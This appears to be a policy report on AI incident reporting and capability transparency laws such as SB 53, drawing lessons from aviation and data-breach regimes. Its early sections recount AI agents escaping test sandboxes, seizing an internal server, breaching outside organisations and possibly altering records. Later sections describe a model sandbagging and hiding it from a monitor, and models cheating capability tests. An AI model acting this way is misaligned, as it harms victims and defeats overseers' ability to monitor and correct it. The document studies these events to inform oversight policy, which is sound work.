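|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: an agent had reached the internet without permission | Probably no report | Probably by 29 May | By 29 May |
| 5 July: agents had administrator control of an internal server | Probably no report | Probably by 8 July | No report |
| 20 July: OpenAI's agents had probably breached Hugging Face | Arguable; by 23 July in New York or 4 August in California | By 23 July | By 23 July |

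The short list does not clearly cover the events of 5 July, when the agents took control of a server inside the company. That was not an escape onto an outside network, and the agents had not necessarily disabled any monitoring. Yet the takeover was the most serious warning OpenAI received before the attack. The list needs another item for a model that gains administrator control of its developer's own systems without permission.

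The phrase "near miss" also needs care because it excludes events that caused harm, which is how *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses it. The Hugging Face breach caused harm, but too little to require a report under SB 53. A law that added near misses but kept the old thresholds for actual harm could require a report when a model almost breaks into a company but not when it succeeds.

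Earlier reports might not have prevented the attack. By 8 July the agents were already back online, and a report that day would have reached the state only three days before the breach began. No small office could have understood it and intervened in that time. A report on 29 May would have left 43 days, long enough to ask questions, but officials might well have set aside a two-paragraph notice about an agent looking for a missing file.

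The reporting duty might have had more effect inside OpenAI, because somebody senior would have had to sign the report and would have learned about the message board in May. But this works only if the law treats one engineering team's knowledge as the company's. If the deadline is counted from when the leaders find out, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

### Breaches that took longer to come out

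AI agents also breached organisations other than Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Matias and Zhang describe other developers quickly identifying similar incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, so Anthropic seems to have found its breaches only then. Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

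Mission Local concludes that SB 53 did not cover any of these either. The deception argument is probably weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because a model doesn't need to deceive anyone if a mistake in the test's settings gives it a path to real computers. For the same reason, a near-miss rule should cover any model that enters an outside system without the owner's permission, whether or not the model "escaped".

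| Incident | Began | Noticed | Became public | Start to notice | Notice to publication | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board in training | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August | 14 days | 71 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' control of an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | By 5 August | 9 days | Up to 31 days | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July | Up to 2 days | At least 3 days | Hugging Face |
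| OpenAI's responsibility for that attack | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | Apparently late July | 30 July | About 3 months | Probably under 10 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents' hijacking of a German website | May | Unclear | September | Unclear | Unclear | Reuters |

Developers published quickly when they found that their models had broken into a company, at least in the two cases where the dates are reasonably clear. They were much slower to disclose events that stayed inside their own systems, although these gave the earliest warning. OpenAI disclosed the message board at a security conference 71 days after one of its teams noticed it, and a reporting deadline would have shortened that delay. Only better monitoring could have shortened the three months in which Anthropic apparently did not know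 what its models had done.

The German case is the most worrying. No developer came forward, and more than three months passed before the public learned of it from a news agency. If OpenAI knew in May, a broader reporting duty could have led it to inform officials by early June, but the duty would have had no effect if OpenAI did not know.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara's brief for GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents like these, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other companies learn from them. It recommends that policymakers:

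1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which would limit the legal risk of reporting;
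7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending the duty to near misses would have changed the most. Together with a lower threshold for actual harm, it would have made the breach of Hugging Face reportable, along with Anthropic's breaches once the company had found them. Adding training and evaluation would matter less in California, because SB 53 already covers incidents at any stage, except deception in tests designed to elicit it. It would matter more in a law that applied only to released models. Without the addition, that law would miss the May message board, which began in training, and most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was never intended for release.

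Better identification of agents could have saved up to a week. Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July, and its investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its agents until 20 July. The agents were still running on 19 July, when they gained control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If every agent's traffic had carried a reliable mark of its owner, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. Agents that can forge credentials might also try to forge or remove such a mark, so it would have to come from equipment they cannot reach.

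A rule on preserving data would have helped the investigators more than the victims. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server. Most of the later transcripts lacked some of an agent's activity, and none recorded the time of each action. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered records after 13 July, when they gained more access to OpenAI's systems. Some of the missing data, such as timestamps of a few bytes each, would have taken little storage.

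A mandatory investigation could have covered the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR left out, especially why the company carried on after 27 June. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in more depth, ideally using independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back.

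But few organisations could do this work. In six days, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. A state that ordered an investigation of every escape would soon run out of qualified people, so it would need a high threshold for investigations even if it set a low one for reports.

The recommendation to check developers' repairs applies directly to the events of early July. OpenAI fixed one flaw in its server, restarted the tests within two days of finding the compromise, and lost containment again through another flaw in the same software. An outside engineer might have asked whether the agents had other ways out. Sharing lessons would have mattered most for Anthropic. If OpenAI had told its competitors in late May that agents were finding routes to the internet, they could have searched their own records two months earlier.

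Safe harbours are the hardest to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches without one. A safe harbour might have encouraged OpenAI to report earlier about the German website, but only if OpenAI knew about it and stayed silent for legal reasons.

The list has no separate item on telling the victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but a small business whose website an agent has hijacked may never learn what happened. Telling the business directly would probably help it more than sending a confidential report to a state office.

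### The case for voluntary disclosure

One could conclude that the system worked well enough without a legal trigger. OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after discovering it, well within New York's 72-hour limit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and METR and Redwood's to 91. Both reports are public. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had found. If OpenAI had done only what SB 53 requires for a reportable incident, it would have sent the state a short confidential notice, and the public would have learned far less.

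These events also caused no mass harm. The agents disrupted some companies and stole some data. Human hackers do the same every week, and states do not usually require a special report to an emergency office each time. A spokesperson for California's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This is a strong argument against assuming that a reporting duty would have produced better information, but a weaker argument that California can rely on goodwill. By the time OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Hugging Face had already publicly reported the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Staying silent would have been dangerous and probably futile. OpenAI faced no such pressure in May or early July, and it published nothing then. It also chose which questions the outside investigators could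 ask.

Arnold and Llerena point out a further weakness of voluntary disclosure, which is that a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI's disclosure led to a state investigation and demands from members of Congress, and its competitors have presumably noticed. A reporting duty that applied to all of them would at least remove the advantage of saying nothing.

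The absence of mass harm is a good reason to keep the reporting duty light. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could require a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the problem, with longer deadlines for events like this one than for emergencies. A short notice in late May would have taken OpenAI very little effort. The report it published in August followed weeks of work by teams across the company, and a state doesn't need to require that much every time an agent gets onto the internet.

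## What reporting rules in aviation, finance and data protection have achieved

Other industries have reported incidents for much longer than AI developers have, so their records give some evidence about whether reporting reduces harm. It can do so in three ways. Suppose hackers steal patient records from a hospital. If the hospital warns its patients, they can freeze their credit before a criminal takes out a loan in their names. Managers who fear having to give such a warning may spend more on security beforehand. And if other hospitals find out how the hackers got in, they can fix the same weakness in their own systems.

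Warning, deterrence and learning, often grouped together as the benefits of "transparency", each depend on a different reader. When a hospital is hacked, for example, patients need to know quickly whether the hackers have their records, while other hospitals need to know about the software flaw. Evidence that a rule achieves one of these benefits is therefore weak evidence that it achieves the others.

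### Warning people whose data was stolen

The best measurements are of American laws that make organisations tell people when their personal data is stolen. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated a 6.1% reduction in a state's identity-theft complaints after it adopted a breach disclosure law, according to *Data Breach Notification Laws* (Sullivan and Maniff, 2016). A working version of the study gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The study used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, and allowed for national trends, income, unemployment and other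 kinds of fraud.

According to Romanosky and colleagues, corporate data breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known. If that share holds for the rest, a 6% overall reduction would mean that the laws prevented about one in six of the thefts they could plausibly affect. Yet few people seem to act on a warning. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took the free credit monitoring they were offered, and in another survey 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored their notification letters. Companies may also have improved their security, or the true effect may be near the bottom of the range. Romanosky and colleagues also found some evidence that the laws worked mainly in the first year, possibly because people got used to the letters.

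Later data support that suspicion. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that these laws should not all be treated as the same, so he estimated the effect of each provision separately. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a "synthetic" comparison state by averaging states without it, weighted so that their combined identity-theft rate closely tracked the adopter's before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the two rates after adoption.

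| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling people | −9.3% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

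These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. FTC complaints capture only part of all identity theft, and the synthetic states matched the real ones poorly in the analysis of deadlines. Despite the 5.6% figure, Kesari writes that there is little evidence the basic duty made a difference. Sullivan and Maniff, using a different method and data up to 2015, reached opposite conclusions about deadlines, encryption and the low-risk exemption. But both studies found less identity theft where companies had to tell regulators and credit agencies. That makes some sense, because a credit agency is better able to act on a warning than a consumer, who may throw the letter away.

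The last row of the table is the oddest because it implies that requiring more notices does harm. One explanation is that people stop reading the notices. Kesari prefers the explanation that a company usually has to investigate a breach before it can claim the exemption, and a company able to investigate properly probably has better security anyway. If he is right, the benefit comes from the investigation, which a law could require whether or not the company has to notify anybody.

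### Deterring carelessness

The evidence that disclosure makes companies more careful is weaker. Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in either the number or the size of data breaches after states passed their laws. But breach counts are an unreliable test. Romanosky and colleagues point out that companies disclose more breaches once the law requires it, so the count can rise while the real number falls. Some research that follows individual firms has found fewer breaches after the laws took effect, so the question is still open.

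*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no sign that customers deserted Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, after thieves stole 56 million payment card numbers from it in 2014. In theory, the risk of losing customers after a breach makes companies take care. The paper compared 20 weeks of debit card sales at 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with sales at 114 that did not. If angry customers were leaving, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business, but there was no evidence that they had.

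The title of that study overstates its findings. Its estimate for sales is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 16%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. One chain's experience also can't show whether the laws work. Still, the result is consistent with other cases. TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, and a year later its quarterly profits had risen by 47%.

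Investors do not punish companies for data breaches much more severely than customers do. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The small, brief fall in share prices suggests that this rule may do little to improve security.

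The SEC wrote the rule for investors, however, and it may serve them well even if it prevents no attacks. Kesari cites evidence that insiders have traded on breaches before the public heard of them, and a deadline leaves them less time to do so. But the rule lets each company judge which incidents are material. In its first months some companies filed before deciding whether an incident was material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such incidents under a different heading so that investors could tell which ones were material. Criminals had also noticed the rule by November 2023, a month before it took effect, when a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

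Disclosure has a better record with pollution than with data breaches. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and Romanosky and colleagues describe research finding that the companies whose share prices fell most after the first reports later cut their emissions most. A factory pollutes every year, so investors can compare its figures with those of its neighbours and with its own from the year before. A data breach, by contrast, may be partly bad luck, and a company that reports none may have failed to notice one. Home Depot apparently learned of its breach from a journalist, months after it began.

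### Learning from near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1976 by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes identifying details, warns the FAA or others about urgent hazards, and publishes the rest in a searchable database. Reporting is voluntary, but people have a strong incentive to report their own accidental violations. If they do so within ten days, the FAA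 will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people are clearly willing to use it. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure. American airlines have become far safer since 1976, but they have also acquired better engines, navigation and collision warnings. The whole country got the system at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it. Nor can they tell from the reports whether a hazard is becoming more common, since people may just have become more willing to report it. The case for the system rests on how it works and on individual hazards that reports revealed. That is decent evidence of learning, but it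 provides no percentage estimate like the one for identity theft.

Aviation safety also relies heavily on independent investigation. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, establishes the probable cause and publishes its findings. Decades of these investigations have shown which near misses resemble real crashes, which makes pilots' reports more useful.

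### Late and unnecessary reports in Europe

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to tell a national regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Organisations that do not yet have all the facts can send the rest later.

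Regulators across Europe receive well over 100,000 of these notifications a year, so the duty does produce reports, but the counts are nearly useless as a measure of danger. The Netherlands has about a quarter of France's population and regularly files several times as many notifications, probably because Dutch companies report more readily rather than because they are that much worse at protecting data.

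Some organisations report late. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a theft of customers' data 22 days late. Others report too much, as companies will when there is a heavy penalty for silence and none for an unnecessary report. In the GDPR's first summer, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week about breaches, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require reports to regulators only when the risk is high, and to allow 96 hours for them. This is a fairly clear admission that the original threshold was too low, but it does not show that the reports failed to reduce harm.

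### The long wait for CIRCIA

The United States has spent more than four years trying to start a similar system for its critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but the reporting duties do not begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rules. Organisations will then have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

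CISA published a draft of the CIRCIA rule in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October, which was still reviewing it on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

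Much of the trouble comes from the rule's scope. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA estimated its draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. Organisations asked for lighter burdens and clearer definitions, and CISA held meetings in June to hear them, which drew more than 1,200 participants according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA had to postpone those meetings from the spring because its parent department's funding lapsed, so some of the delay was unrelated to the rule's content.

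Duplication is the other complaint. About 72,000 of the covered organisations are defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the military, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). A contractor with listed shares may also have to tell the SEC. Under the draft, a company would not have to report to CISA if it had reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share the information. This is sensible, but works only once the agencies have signed those agreements. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in late September that the final rule had received "a lot of attention" on this point, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

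CIRCIA has not yet required any reports, so it has not yet prevented any harm. It does show how much a legislature risks when it leaves who must report to a later rule. SB 53 avoided this risk by setting its thresholds in the statute. Its definition of an incident proved too narrow for the breaches of 2026, but California found that out within a year.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Warning victims should also help with cyberattacks. A company whose credentials an AI agent has stolen can cancel them, just as a patient can freeze their credit, and it will probably respond more reliably than most people who receive a breach letter. SB 53 does not require developers to send such warnings. Warnings would help much less with a biological weapon, although they could give hospitals and health officials more time to prepare.

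Fear of publicity probably matters least. California keeps incident reports confidential, which weakens any pressure from publicity, and retailers' experience suggests this pressure was never very strong. A legislature that wants developers to take more care should rely on penalties or direct security duties rather than embarrassment.

Learning is the most promising use of reports, partly because so few companies develop frontier models. An AI office could quickly contact every large developer, whereas CISA may have to sort reports from hundreds of thousands of organisations. But the small number of developers would also make aviation's kind of confidentiality less effective. NASA can conceal the identity of one of hundreds of thousands of pilots by deleting a name and a flight number, but that would not disguise one of a handful of developers. Developers would need some other assurance to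 report candidly, such as limits on how officials can use their reports. NASA's system also protects individuals, not airlines, and a similar channel for engineers might have brought OpenAI's message board to somebody's attention in May.

Learning from incidents also requires people to describe them in the same terms. In November CISA added questions to its voluntary reporting form based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for hackers' methods, so that analysts can spot connected attacks. AI developers have no equally settled way to explain why a model misbehaved. For much the same event, one company might blame the model's training, another the test and a third the sandbox. Until researchers agree on causes, a form could at least be used to collect facts that do not depend on a theory, such as which safeguards were off, what the model gained access to and when the first alarm sounded.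 AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate the worst cases.

Even a successful AI reporting law would be very hard to evaluate. The study of identity theft drew on an average of almost 240,000 complaints a year. By contrast, if a law reduced serious AI incidents from an average of four a year to three, researchers would need about 55 years of records from before the law and 55 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming the incidents were independent of one another. Legislators will have to judge the law by results that appear sooner, such as how many developers fixed a flaw after another company reported it, and how long they took.

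## Transparency about dangerous capabilities: what to publish and what to withhold

Officials learn from incident reports after something has gone wrong, but a developer's own tests can reveal a danger earlier, while the model is still inside the company. Transparency duties exist to make developers disclose some of those test results. How much anyone learns from the disclosures depends on how good the tests are and what the developer leaves out.

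### How a developer finds a dangerous capability

A developer first sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's voluntary safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main ones. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. Anthropic's threshold for its ASL-3 safeguards was similar to High and covered significant help to people with basic technical training.

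Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so they measure skills that a weapon-maker would need. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released on 3 September, includes four tests of this skill. The cut-off for three of them is roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reached. The cut-off for the fourth, which tests hands-on knowledge, is the score of the experts' most common answers.

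Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions, so its raw scores can understate how many it could answer correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
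| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changes the result only on hands-on knowledge, where it makes a difference of 16 questions out of 60. Astra then passes three of the four cut-offs, though OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, and accepts that studies in real laboratories might lead it to change that classification. Anthropic made a similar judgement in 2025, when it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so.

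When testing for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra that does not refuse requests. Neither version reached the cut-off on any of the four current tests. Removing refusals did not always raise the score. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a cut-off of 0.60.

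OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets that threshold if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

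Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. On one task it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled. OpenAI's experts supervised more convincing trials, in which they gave Astra source code and ordinary tools but no hints, and asked it to break into a widely used browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

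Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have chosen different targets or meant different things by "hardened". The word "Critical" hides uncertainty about how far the ability extends.

Tests with the safeguards switched on measure what an ordinary customer could get out of the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer should publish results with the safeguards on and off, because a thief who stole the weights would get the model without most of its protections.

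Testing models without safeguards can itself cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, deliberately tests them with open internet access and some filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026 the institute discovered that agents in one of its tests had attacked real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of the 19 attacks to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

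Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones, because a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, Astra's accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide that it was underperforming, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it does the same unprompted. But OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour.

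### What developers must disclose

In California, a large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its safety framework. The law does not prescribe any tests or define "summary", so a developer whose framework called for one modest test could apparently describe it in a paragraph. Developers also set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report.

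The report isn't due until deployment, so a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears about it. The confidential summaries of internal-use risk partly fill this gap. California's emergency office must restrict them to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. According to the National Law Review, New York's current guidance makes them due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If a developer completed an assessment on 2 January, the state might not see a summary until 30 April, almost four months later, which is too slow for a finding as serious as the one about Astra.

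The ban on materially misleading statements matters most when every published figure is true. Suppose OpenAI had published only that Astra scored 63% on hands-on knowledge against a cut-off of 80%. Readers would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to reach the cut-off, although it had refused to answer 16 of the 22 questions it missed. SB 53 probably forbids this, but it excuses statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The ban is also hard to enforce when only the company knows which results it left out.

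California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety and national security, so how they explain a redaction matters a good deal. Readers learn something useful from "we removed the names of two products whose makers have not yet fixed these flaws", but not from "we removed sensitive information". California and New York both require developers to keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 gives nobody an express right to read it, so an unjustified redaction could easily go unnoticed.

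The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts this with California, where the reports are public. A company that follows the European code of practice sends the regulator a full report on each model and publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator therefore gets details that a company may redact in California. But independent scientists can't find mistakes in a report they never see, and a regulator short of specialists may miss them too.

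### Who benefits from publication

Users are the most obvious audience, but there is little evidence that disclosures change their behavior. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026), a short version of the Astra card, on the day of release. Business customers may be more attentive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the four companies it scores that sell mainly to other businesses earn about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. That is consistent with customers demanding information, but four companies are too few to prove it.

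The evidence is better that publication warns defenders. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which gave security teams 27 days' notice before the release. SB 53 would have let OpenAI wait until release day. After the release, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* used the published findings to warn the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software. The information evidently reached people who could use it, though nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

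Publication should also let people compare models, but so far it does this badly. OpenAI reported 55.8% on a virology test, or 63.1% after adjusting for refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran what appears to be the same test and reported 57.8%. Part of the difference comes from how each organisation scores refusals. If a model answers a share *c* of all questions correctly and refuses a share *r*, OpenAI's adjusted score is *c* + *r*, while SecureBio excludes refused questions and reports *c* / (1 − *r*). SecureBio's method would give about 60% on OpenAI's own run.

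A legislature could easily fix this problem by requiring developers to publish *c* and *r*. Differences in test conditions are harder to remove, so outsiders who run several models through the same test are a better source of comparisons. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on long attack scenarios of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What publication can damage

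The most serious worry is that attackers will learn something from a report. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems may still be vulnerable. It also withheld its detailed biological weapons scenarios from the public. These precautions are sensible, but they mostly concern methods. The finding alone that a model can break into a browser helps an attacker much less, and everyone else needs to know it. The evidence that publication helps attackers is mostly reasoning about what they could do with the details, and it includes no known attack that began with a system card.

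Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds companies most opaque about their training data and computing power, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves from competitors. But a developer can say whether its model helps novices make weapons without revealing either. Secrecy about computing power is more of a problem, because computing power determines whether the American laws apply.

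Disclosing dangerous capabilities can also be good advertising, since a model that is very good at hacking is presumably good at other kinds of programming. Constellation Research describes Anthropic and OpenAI as playing "dueling banjos with cybersecurity disclosures", and links to an article about whether one of Anthropic's disclosures was marketing. This is only a suspicion. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its best cyber abilities, which it would be unlikely to do just for publicity. Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

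False precision is the best-documented harm. The 36.4% cut-off for unpublished protocols rests on the performance of 12 scientists, so one or two unusually good ones could have moved it noticeably. Astra's 48.4% is based on 156 questions, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way. UK AISI reports that raising the limit on computing power also changes the measured ability. It also reports that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

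OpenAI found a related flaw in a biology test that it has since retired. The test designers meant to conceal how many of five candidate proteins were correct, but some early versions of the model inferred the number from a variable name that included "single_true". Publishing such flaws helps other testers avoid them. Developers should also publish a range for each score, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

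### One finding written for three readers

Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model gives significant help with a biological weapon. All the figures below are invented. The public version might read:

> Without its safeguards, our model gives significant help in planning the use of a known biological weapon. We gave an exercise to people with biology degrees but no laboratory experience. Of the 20 who used the model without safeguards, 11 reached our experts' pass mark, compared with 3 of 20 who had only internet search. The true difference could be from about 13 to 67 percentage points. This was a paper exercise, so we do not know whether anyone could have made a weapon. With safeguards on, 4 of 20 reached the pass mark. We will release the model only with those safeguards. We have left out the tasks and answers because they could help an attacker. An outside laboratory has seen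 them and agrees with our conclusion.

The laboratory would need enough to disagree:

> You will have ten working days with the model, with and without safeguards, on an isolated network. You will also have the tasks, the marking guide, every participant's score and the model's settings. Two of our seven markers thought the pass mark was too low. We ask you to repeat the exercise with your own markers and try to defeat the filters. You may publish your conclusions without our approval, after we have checked them together for hazardous details.

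A regulator has to decide whether to intervene:

> On 4 March we concluded that the model crosses our biological threshold. Our safety team recommended releasing it with safeguards on 2 April. One member of the review board dissented, because testers got past the filters in 3 of 50 sustained attempts. Eighteen employees can use the version without safeguards. If a new way past the filters is found and we cannot block it within 24 hours, we will withdraw the model. Your specialists may inspect the test materials on our premises.

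The regulator receives less scientific detail than the laboratory but more information about the company's decisions. Keeping the tasks out of government files also leaves one fewer copy to steal.

The three versions have to support the same conclusion. The public version above leaves out that 3 of 50 attempts succeeded. It should probably include this figure, because readers may otherwise overestimate the safeguards, and the figure would help an attacker very little.

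SB 53 would require only the public version, and a shorter one would probably comply. The company would not have to give an outside laboratory anything. The state receives summaries about internal use, but no fuller version of the assessment made for release. OpenAI already does something close to this three-part disclosure voluntarily. It published a summary of an internal report on Astra's safeguards and showed its biological scenarios to selected outsiders. California could add the missing part by requiring large developers to send the state their unredacted reports, provided the receiving office could keep them secure.

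A company that has to write up a dangerous capability in three forms may prefer not to look for it, which is a serious problem for any disclosure duty. Companies may also challenge the duty in court as compelled speech.

### How much developers disclose in practice

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it describes what companies disclosed without that law in force. It gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford Report (2025) describes three groups of companies, averaging about 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest.

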